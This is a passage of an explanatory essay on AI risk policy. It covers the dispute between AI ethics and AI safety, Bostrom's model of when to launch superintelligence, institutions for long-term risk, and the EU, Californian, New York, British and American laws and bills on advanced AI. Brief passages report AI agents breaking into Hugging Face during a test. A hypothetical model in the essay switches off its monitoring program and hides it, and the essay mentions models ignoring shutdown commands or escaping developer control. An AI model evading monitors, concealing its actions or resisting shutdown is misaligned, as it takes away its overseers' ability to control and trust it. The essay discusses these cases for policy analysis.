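| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they occur (1–10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. Of the increases, only the one of 0.18 remained statistically significant after the correction. People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

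*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, treats this result as proof that the distraction claim is false. That conclusion is too strong, because participants saw a handful of headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. Participants also rated each danger on its own scale, so they could mark both as serious, but a minister with one bill to introduce or a foundation with one grant to give has to choose. Hoes herself was more cautious, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

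### Money, research and legislative time

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places his own work mostly on the safety side, explains why the effect on resources could go either way. Suppose AI safety gets 20 units of funding and AI ethics gets 80. If safety's funding doubles to 40 and the total stays at 100, ethics drops to 60. But if funders alarmed about catastrophe raise the total to 130, ethics gets 90.

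He cites two early attempts to find out which happens. Erich Grunewald looked at several indicators of attention and resources for AI ethics after two open letters about AI risk attracted enormous publicity in spring 2023. Most of the evidence pointed to a substantial increase during the rest of that year, but ChatGPT had appeared only a few months before the letters and could have raised interest in every AI problem at once. In an experiment by Daniel Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on AI ethics.

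The size of one budget does not show that it displaced other work. SIPRI researchers put philanthropy for speculative existential risks at $110–130 million in 2024, but that money displaced work on discrimination or privacy only if the donors would otherwise have funded it. Some would have bought bednets, and others might have given nothing. As Jecker and colleagues point out, William MacAskill concedes that longtermism favours moving resources from present concerns such as global poverty towards preventing extinction. So the displacement may be real but mainly affect causes unrelated to AI.

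The evidence that concern about distant catastrophe takes legislative time away from present harms is mostly anecdotal. O'Shaughnessy describes Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he discussed hypothetical future systems and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright. The hearing shows how a witness can use a distant danger to avoid discussing a present one. It is much less certain that Congress would otherwise have passed a privacy law, since it had failed to pass a comprehensive one for years before anyone there discussed superintelligence. A better test would compare committee hours, agency staff and research grants over several years in countries where fear of catastrophe rose at different times.

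Current evidence gives little support to the claim that attention to distant catastrophe makes the public care less about present harms, and it has not shown that such attention diverts resources from them. The distraction argument is strongest where capacity is fixed, such as at a summit with a two-day agenda.

### Who gains power from talk of catastrophe

A company that warns about its own product may also be advertising it. OpenAI has said that its future systems could have "power beyond any technology yet created", a claim that could attract investors as well as alarm regulators. An essayist in Undark suggested another motive, which is that developers sacrifice far less by drawing attention to a hypothetical threat than by dealing with the harm their products do now. Jecker and colleagues argue that AI companies have a conflict of interest because they profit from the technology while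 leading the public debate about its ethics.

Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. O'Shaughnessy objects to licences for training advanced models because open-source developers and small firms would struggle to comply. A hypothetical licence that required $5 million in tests and paperwork would add 0.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. A law can avoid this by exempting cheaper runs, but as training becomes cheaper, lawmakers will have to lower the threshold or leave dangerous models unlicensed.

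OpenAI's lobbying supports part of this account, because the company asked for rules on future systems while resisting some on its existing ones. Altman told Congress that the licences he wanted were "not for what these models are capable of today", and O'Shaughnessy says that the White House commitments mirrored the company's lobbying. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials not to class general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act.

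In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government. The bill dealt with catastrophic harm and applied mainly to the most expensive models, so it resembled the kind of law that big developers supposedly want. The record fits a simpler explanation, that companies favour rules they expect to find easy to follow and oppose those that would soon constrain them. Investors who oppose such rules also have interests at stake.

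The capture argument also does not explain why so many people without an AI company share the fear. The signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence want to prohibit the leading developers' main project, which is hard to explain as marketing. A lawmaker can judge a proposal by asking whether it could stop the company that suggested it. Amodei's plan to let regulators block training inside a company could stop Anthropic, whereas a licence that existing developers received automatically would mostly stop newcomers.

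Governments may gain power as well. O'Shaughnessy notes that when officials treat superintelligence as an urgent threat, they move decisions to bodies such as the US National Security Council and the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little or no say. He also fears that the United States, believing superintelligence is imminent, could restrict China's access to chips more harshly than the benefits would justify. Jecker and colleagues add that people who want to maximise the good of a vast future may find it easy to justify violating the rights of people alive now. Cremer and Kemp ask whose values define the catastrophe, which matters more if that definition can trigger emergency powers.

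People who fear AI catastrophe have good reason to worry about concentrated power too, because many of them count a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe. An agency that could shut down every data centre in a country would reduce the danger from a rogue AI but increase the danger from whoever controlled the agency. Judicial review and expiry dates on the agency's powers would lower the risk of abuse without giving up much protection against a rogue AI.

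### Bostrom's case for speed

Delaying advanced AI could also lead to deaths that it would have prevented. Jecker and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to halicin and abaucin, antibiotics that researchers found with the help of AI in 2020 and 2023. These examples support developing specialised systems more than racing to superintelligence. Jecker and colleagues reply that it might be impossible in practice to tell which research is dangerous, so a moratorium on advanced AI could also stop useful work.

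The most ambitious argument for speed comes from Bostrom, who is better known for warning about the risks of superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. His 2014 book had already considered this question, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, noted that concern for present people favours speed. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die.

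His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing, and everyone then has the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once, with probability x. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

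If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400). The initial risk is p₀, and it shrinks continuously at a rate r. The best time to launch is then:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

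If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch at once. These are some of the results listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once | At once | At once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | At once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
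| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The risk falls each year by a proportion of its current level, so a 10% fall takes a risk of 20% down to 18%. Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk very quickly, and achieves little if research reduces it very slowly.

The best time to launch superintelligence can change drastically with the assumptions. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best in the basic model. If people also discount future years of life at 3%, waiting 29 years is best. If life after superintelligence would be twice as good as well, launching at once is best again.

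Bostrom then divides the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody has a system capable of AGI, so researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. In the second, they can study the system itself and use it in their work. He expects safety to improve very quickly for the first weeks or months of this second phase, then more slowly. He therefore favours moving fast until the system exists, then pausing before its full deployment, usually for months or a few years. He calls this policy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

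He also thinks some people have more reason than others to want speed. An 80-year-old may not survive a ten-year delay, and someone who is sick or very poor has less to lose. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore prefer an earlier date.

### Problems with the timing model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out everyone who might live in the future. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but thought it worth working out as one part of a fuller view. His earlier work on existential risk mostly took the opposite standpoint, under which even a very long delay can be worthwhile.

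An average also doesn't show who dies. Consider a variation on Bostrom's simple model in which a treatment kills 97 of every hundred people and lets the other three live for 1,400 years. The average would be 42 years, which is better than 40, but hardly any group of a hundred would agree to it. Bostrom recognises that people may value extra years less as lives get longer. When he allows for this, the best delays usually get longer, but most are still short.

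The death rate Bostrom uses is a more serious problem for short delays. He assumes a constant risk of death of one in 40 per year, which would mean about 200 million deaths annually. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the world's population. The rates differ because most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the risk from launching superintelligence falls by 10% a year, his formula implies launching once that risk has dropped to about 19%. With the actual death rate, the figure is about 6%, so someone who starts with a risk of 20% should wait roughly a decade instead of eight months.

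The two-phase version depends on the period between building the system and deploying it. Bostrom allows that the world may be more dangerous during that period, but he places the risk of an AI catastrophe at the launch. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any launch. If a more capable system could escape in the same way, building it sooner would bring forward the danger as well as the opportunity to study the system. Bostrom also assumes the burst of safety progress. Safety tests may reveal little about the danger. In his model of them, Bostrom assumes that a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

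Readers on LessWrong raised two further possibilities. One is that a few people might control a superintelligence that obeyed them perfectly and use it to dominate everyone else forever. The model omits this outcome, which could be worse than death. The other is that medicine might extend lives without superintelligence, which Bostrom accepts would justify a longer wait. He calculates that if the rate of age-related decline were going to fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for superintelligence would lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years would now.

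Häggström's main objection in *Full speed ahead!* is that Bostrom does not mention consent. People care about their grandchildren and the survival of humanity as well as their own lifespan, and Häggström doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He is only guessing about the average person, but his guess is a good reason to ask people before calculating on their behalf.

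### What a short delay costs

The same figures support an argument for caution. In six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's delay, about 7 million people die, or about 0.09% of humanity. Suppose, very generously to the case for speed, that superintelligence would have ended all death from its first day and that Anthropic's delay postponed it for everyone by six weeks. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.09 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

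To be worthwhile, a full year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction from AI by about 0.76 percentage points. That is twice the superforecasters' median estimate of the total risk this century, so by their estimate the delay could not be worthwhile. If the risk is 3%, as the AI experts estimate, the delay would have to remove a quarter of it. Christiano puts the risk of a takeover within the next year at about 10%. If a takeover killed everyone, which is far from certain, removing a thirteenth of that risk would be enough. Binder's earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), also led to a mixed conclusion. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he warned that selfish actors would accept even larger risks.

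These figures depend on people using the delay to make AI safer, and Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come so early that people refuse to pause again when it matters. Work might move to secret or military projects. If chips and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, progress might be explosive once the pause ends. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers when a leading developer gives up some of its lead, because the pause ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's delay is of this type, though it can't last long for the same reason. The case for speed is therefore much stronger against an indefinite global ban than against a short delay late in development.

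### Attempts at reconciliation

In 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone proposed that researchers stop relying on the division between near-term and long-term problems. They split it into four questions: whether the work concerns present or much more advanced AI, whether the effects are immediate or lasting, how certain the effects are, and how extreme they are. A discriminatory hiring program, for example, is a present system that could shape a generation's careers. Häggström reaches a similar conclusion because he finds it confusing to call an event "long-term" if many leading experts think it may happen this decade. Better labels would remove some false disagreements, but a funder who cares most about extreme outcomes would still reject many of the same applications.

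Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested in 2021 that the two communities look for "incompletely theorized agreements", Cass Sunstein's term for cases in which people support the same measure for different reasons. The joint article by Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo and colleagues is a good example. Such agreements are harder to keep once someone has to interpret them. If an auditor has time for only one test, a person who supported the audit out of concern about discrimination and a person who supported it out of concern about rogue AI will want different tests.

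The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to connect present harms to distant catastrophe. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse it cannot recover from. For example, a country may get through a long power cut if its people trust emergency broadcasts and have some savings. The same power cut could lead to widespread violence if years of fake videos have destroyed that trust and automation has taken people's jobs.

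If she is right, work on misinformation and unemployment is also work on existential risk, and much of the distraction argument no longer applies. Her idea is hard to test, because almost any harm could be one more step towards a collapse. To use it, a regulator would need to know which harms reinforce one another and how close society is to its limit. Reducing these harms would also do little to stop a superintelligence that took over suddenly, so the idea widens the range of dangers without showing how to divide a budget among them.

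Häggström hopes that AI ethicists and safety researchers will unite against those who want AI companies to race ahead unhindered. He finds that demands that the other side be quiet come overwhelmingly from the ethics side, though as a safety advocate he may notice these more. He attributes the remaining conflict mainly to disagreement over whether the existential risk is real. If it is a fantasy, spending on it is a waste, whatever words are used. His psychological explanations for why ethicists dismiss the risk are admittedly speculative and do not bear on whether they are right.

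Critics and safety researchers also differ in their aims. The critic Émile Torres suspects that safety researchers will join the race to build superintelligence as soon as they think they can control it, and some of them would indeed want to. Torres considers the project itself flawed, so a proof of safety would end the alliance between such critics and safety researchers.

### A shared policy and a forced choice

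Suppose a welfare office wants an AI agent to decide claims for housing benefit. A law could require the office to keep a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot alter, let independent experts examine the record, and name an official who can switch the agent off. A claimant whom the agent wrongly rejects could use the record in an appeal, and researchers could check whether the agent refuses some ethnic groups more often. The record would also show whether the agent had used passwords it was not supposed to have. The law would cost money and need strict privacy rules, but people worried about present harms and people worried about distant catastrophe would each have good reason to support it, even if the other group's fears proved groundless.

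Openly releasing a powerful model's weights is a harder case. Once the weights are public, a hospital in Mozambique can adapt the model to local languages and run it without depending on an American company, and researchers can test it for discrimination without asking the developer's permission. But criminals can also remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. A ban on open release would reduce the danger of a catastrophic attack but leave more power with the companies that keep their weights private.

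A government could narrow the conflict by allowing release when similar models are already public, since another would add little danger. It could also make developers give hospitals and researchers cheap access to the models they keep private. But hospitals would still depend on the developer, which could raise its prices or withdraw the service. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to accept that dependence for the first model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, and people in Mozambique would have little say.

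## Long-term risk in public institutions and law

A minister who delays the release of a powerful AI model may never be able to show that the delay prevented any harm, but hospitals that wanted the model will notice its absence at once. Every successful precaution has this problem, and it is worse when the danger develops slowly or has never occurred. Several countries have tried to build institutions that correct for it.

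### Why governments neglect such risks

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared US presidential election results with federal disaster spending. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. A president who cared only about winning would therefore spend too little on preparation.

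The benefits of a precaution are also spread across many people. Cutting the risk of everyone's death by one in a million is worth $3.4 billion to Americans as a whole, but only $10 to each of them. If the precaution cost five AI developers $200 million each, every developer would have good reason to hire lobbyists, while hardly anyone would write to a senator about a $10 benefit. Later generations might gain the most, but they cannot lobby for the precaution.

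Governments also tend to legislate after disasters. In 1962 the US Congress tightened its rules on testing medicines after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Legislators cannot hear testimony from victims of a danger that has no precedent.

Asteroids are a partial exception. In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, although none had struck in recorded history. But people had watched the fragments of a comet hit Jupiter four years earlier, and the search needed only telescopes and didn't require any industry to stop doing anything.

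### Four attempts to look further ahead

The US Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress its own experts. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, chose what the office studied. The office could not propose laws or block anything, but members of Congress used its work. Its 1983 review of lie detectors found little scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

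In 1995 a new Republican majority that had promised to cut Congress's own spending stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $22 million a year. Critics said its reports took too long and other agencies could do the work. Some Republicans also resented its doubts about Ronald Reagan's missile shield. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, who wrote a book about the office, thought it had deliberately made itself neutral so that it could serve both parties. That neutrality made its reports useful but left it with few defenders. Congress never repealed the law that created the office, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. Since 2019 a team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, has done similar work, including assessments of generative AI.

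Finland's parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members, all sitting MPs, seldom handle bills. They mostly choose their own subjects, and they respond to a report on the future that each government submits once a term. This routine is probably the committee's most lasting effect, because it makes every government put some long-term thinking in writing. The political scientists Vesa Koskimaa and Tapio Raunio found in a 2020 study that the committee encouraged debate about the long term but had much less influence on policy. The committee took up AI early and held a hearing with the language model GPT-3 in 2021, though this suggests interest in the technology more than oversight of it.

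Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. It also created a commissioner who can review what they do and make recommendations. A public body must publish its response, but it may decline the advice if it gives reasons. In 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a planned motorway near Newport, costed at about £1.6 billion, that the commissioner had opposed. He cited both the cost and the environmental damage, so it is hard to say how much the Act contributed.

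The courts have given the Act little weight either. When parents invoked it against a school closure, a High Court judge called its duty "deliberately vague, general and aspirational". The Act binds public bodies, not companies, so it could affect how a Welsh council buys an AI system but not whether a company trains one.

Israel's commissioner for future generations had the strongest powers. From 2001 Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge, could demand information from state bodies, examine bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion. Near the end of a parliamentary session, a request for time could threaten a bill. Members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, complained that the office interfered with their work. When Shoham's term ended in 2006, long before advanced AI was a policy issue, they appointed no successor, and they later abolished the post.

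Finland's committee has lasted more than thirty years with almost no power to delay anything. Israel's commissioner could delay bills, and the post was gone after five years. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but legislators evidently tolerate advice more readily than a veto. A body meant to restrain AI development would need some protection against politicians who object to its work, such as funding for several years at a time.

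### The official American assessment

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and treats the risk of extinction separately as existential risk. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency must assess such risks for the next 30 years, repeat the assessment every ten years and plan how to protect civilians. The risks include pandemics, nuclear war and emerging technologies.

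RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, produced the *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis and colleagues, 2024). It covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The researchers could use craters and rock layers to estimate how often impacts and eruptions happen. They had no such record for AI and described its risk mostly in words. They thought AI's main effect could be to make other dangers worse, for example by helping someone design a virus or by weakening the institutions that would respond. They also took seriously the possibility that people would lose control over important decisions.

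This was a sensible way to handle a risk that nobody can measure, and it avoided the false precision that Narayanan and Kapoor criticize. The ten-year timetable is harder to defend. It suits supervolcanoes, which behave much as they did a century ago, but AI changes faster. RAND finished its assessment before AI agents had broken into any company, and the next one is not due until the 2030s. The Act also gives no one authority over AI developers.

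### The discount rate as government policy

American agencies have to follow the White House's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, known as Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, they had to discount future benefits at both 3% and 7% a year. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced these rates with 2%, falling gradually for effects further in the future. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the revision and restore the 2003 version.

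The difference is large even over the 30 years that the catastrophic-risk law covers. This is what preventing $1 billion of damage 30 years from now is worth today:

| Yearly rate | Present value | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $552 million | 2023 guidance |
| 3% | $412 million | 2003 guidance, now restored |
| 7% | $131 million | 2003 guidance, now restored |

So a precaution costing $450 million would have passed the test in 2024 and failed it in 2026, even though the danger was the same. The older guidance lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate when a rule affects later generations, but only as a supplement. The change matters far less for a catastrophe expected within a few years.

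Neither version helps much with the harder problem of estimating how likely the damage is. An agency that wanted to regulate superintelligence would still have to put a probability in its analysis and defend that estimate in court.

### How AI laws deal with harm that has not happened

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers based on how much computing they used to train a model and, in the American laws, partly on their revenue. This let lawmakers avoid putting a probability on the risk. Developers covered by the laws must look for dangers and report what they find. These requirements are mainly what Casper and colleagues call process rules.

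The EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk much more narrowly, as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident of a listed kind, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or evading its developer's control. In 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill that would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul obtained amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

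| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | No fixed number | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same as California |
| Computing used in training | Above 10²⁵ operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations |
| Revenue | No minimum | Fullest duties above $500 million a year | Above $500 million a year |
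| Main duties | Test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar, but with incident reports within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
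| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a company with $2 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be about $60 million. A single violation in California would cost it at most $1 million, which is less than it may spend on a day of training. The American laws therefore depend more on publicity. The state can penalise a company for breaking the promises in its published framework, but the company largely decides what to promise.

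The operations used in training are simple to count, and a developer knows the figure before training ends. But the count is only a rough guide to danger, and a threshold based on it goes out of date. Suppose that each year, better methods cut the computing needed to build an equally capable model to a third of the previous year's amount. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year, which is under the American threshold, and 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years, which is under the European one. The European Commission can adjust its threshold and can designate a smaller model as risky. In California, a state department recommends updates every year, but the legislature has to adopt them.

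### One system under each law

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The company lets the model plan and run AI experiments with little human direction, but does not sell it. During this work, the model switches off a monitoring program and hides what it has done, though nobody is hurt.

The model is 30 times over the EU's threshold, but the EU's duties apply to developers that put a model on the European market. The Act exempts research and testing before that point, and a model that stays inside an American company may never come under it. If the company planned a European release, it would have to tell the Commission about the model and deal with the fault. The Commission could then demand changes or order a recall.

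California would learn more, and sooner, because SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The hidden shutdown of the monitor would count as a critical safety incident if it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the company would have 15 days to report it. From January, New York would require a report within 72 hours. Under these laws, neither state could order the company to switch off the model.

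The main weakness of the existing rules for superintelligence research is their treatment of automated research inside a laboratory, which may be the dangerous step. The law with the largest fines covers that stage least. The laws that do cover it give officials information but no power to halt the research, so California's emergency office might learn of a problem and be unable to stop the company from continuing.

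### The British bill to prohibit superintelligence

Two bills from September 2026 would treat this imaginary company very differently. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the first in the House of Commons on 8 September, under a procedure that lets a backbencher argue briefly for a new law. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

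ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can get round or overpower the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition avoids any argument over whether a machine is cleverer than people, but it also creates a problem of proof, since a court would have to decide whether a system had these capabilities before the system used them.

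So the draft relies on what it calls precursors, which are warning signs and ingredients:

- Resources, beginning with computing power. Large suppliers would have to record who uses it, how much and for what.
- Skills that bring a system closer to superintelligence. The draft lists cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human direction.
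- Accelerants, meaning research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names automated AI research.

Intentionally working on an accelerant would be a crime in itself. The imaginary company would break the law as soon as it let its model direct research without human approval at each important stage, even if the model never touched the monitor. Its executives could go to prison for life. The company could face a fine of £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would order the model destroyed.

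The draft also gives developers little protection for voluntary safety work. A developer could not defend itself by showing that it had followed its own safety code or hoped to benefit humanity. In deciding whether someone had been reckless, a court would give credit for extra precautions that prevented superintelligence but not for those that managed its risks, such as research on controlling it. This distinction makes sense if, as Sobel says, nobody can control such a system. But if control is possible, the law would discourage some of the research that could show it.

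The draft law could also expose people doing useful work to prosecution. Engineers who train a model to find flaws in a power grid's software may also make it better at attacking the grid. Under the draft, a material improvement in a listed skill creates a presumption of substantial risk, although prosecutors would still have to show that the engineers acted unreasonably. Few existing laws have a safeguard as good as the draft's requirement that ministers explain to Parliament how each required precaution reduces a particular danger and why it restricts no more than necessary. Ministers would have to review that explanation at least every six months.

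### Whether the British bill could pass

British ministers had accepted the basic concern before the bill appeared. In December 2025, the junior minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that the possible development of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Eight weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked in the House of Lords what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

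The government does not support Sobel's bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that the government was exploring narrower measures on national security. More than 70 MPs and peers then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, counts 15 former ministers among them. The bill's second reading was due on 13 November. Bills of this kind rarely become law without government help, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to get much further.

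The same article reports that the government rejected a "kill switch", a power to turn off an AI model in an emergency, and argues that such a power would work only with international agreement. That argument is only partly convincing, because Britain could cut the electricity to a data centre in Britain, even though it could not switch off copies running abroad.

The bill's supporters continued to raise the subject in Parliament. Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, obtained the first Commons chamber debate on regulating advanced AI, set for 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) quotes his argument that "we owe it to future generations to act while we still can". This argument applies the Welsh Act's reasoning to a subject that the Act cannot cover. Lake also cited a warning that superintelligence could threaten humanity's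 existence within this decade, so his case does not depend on concern for people who are not yet born.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that current employees of AI companies, including an OpenAI safety researcher, endorsed the bill.

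The sponsors' announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human performance "across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. The first criterion could be easy to meet. A model that beat people at most written tasks but could do little on its own might qualify, and Elon Musk already claims that superintelligence is here. The second could cover a system that was good only at designing viruses. A regulator would need tests for both, and the developers would dispute them.

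The imaginary company would have to stop during the pause if its model counted as advanced. Individuals who broke the rules could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to ignore a shutdown command. These rules would give someone outside the laboratory real power to halt research. But the length of the pause would depend on how quickly Congress funded the department and the department wrote its rules, which could take years.

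The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026. Common Dreams reported that after the November elections, Sanders urged "the new Democratic majority" to pass it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* quotes Trump telling the United Nations that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI".

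### Could anyone enforce a worldwide ban?

Both bills would commit their governments to seeking a ban abroad, since a prohibition in one country may only move the research to another. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, rejects the companies' proposals to pace development because he argues that a slower route would still end in superintelligence. He wants a coalition of countries to ban superintelligence at home and deter everyone else from developing it, without a global regulator.

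In Persuasion, Miotti argues that such a ban would be practical because advanced AI needs an industry that is hard to hide. One Taiwanese company makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print them. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and researchers have used freely available satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

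A satellite can show that a data centre exists but not what its chips are computing, so inspectors would need access to the buildings or to records of chip use. Miotti compares his proposal to nuclear arms control and notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the world has survived the spread of nuclear weapons to nine countries, whereas one successful violation of a superintelligence ban might be enough for disaster. Miotti accepts that monitoring will get harder as developers need less hardware. That gives governments a reason to start counting chips now, even if they have not decided what to prohibit.

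### Promises between governments and companies

The agreements governments have reached are much weaker than the bills. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026) describes its main promises as internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. It could still make a difference if the companies published the auditor's findings.

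Four days earlier, the United States had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The agreement limits neither country's research, but an official who sees a strange cyberattack could use the channel to ask the other side about it before assuming the worst. Regular talks could also help officials get to know one another, which any later treaty would require.

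Britain hopes to make more progress through the G20, the group of the largest economies, which it leads in 2027. On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point, citing a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute as finding "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. The institute said it was highly uncertain, but few official bodies have come so close to endorsing the developers' warnings.

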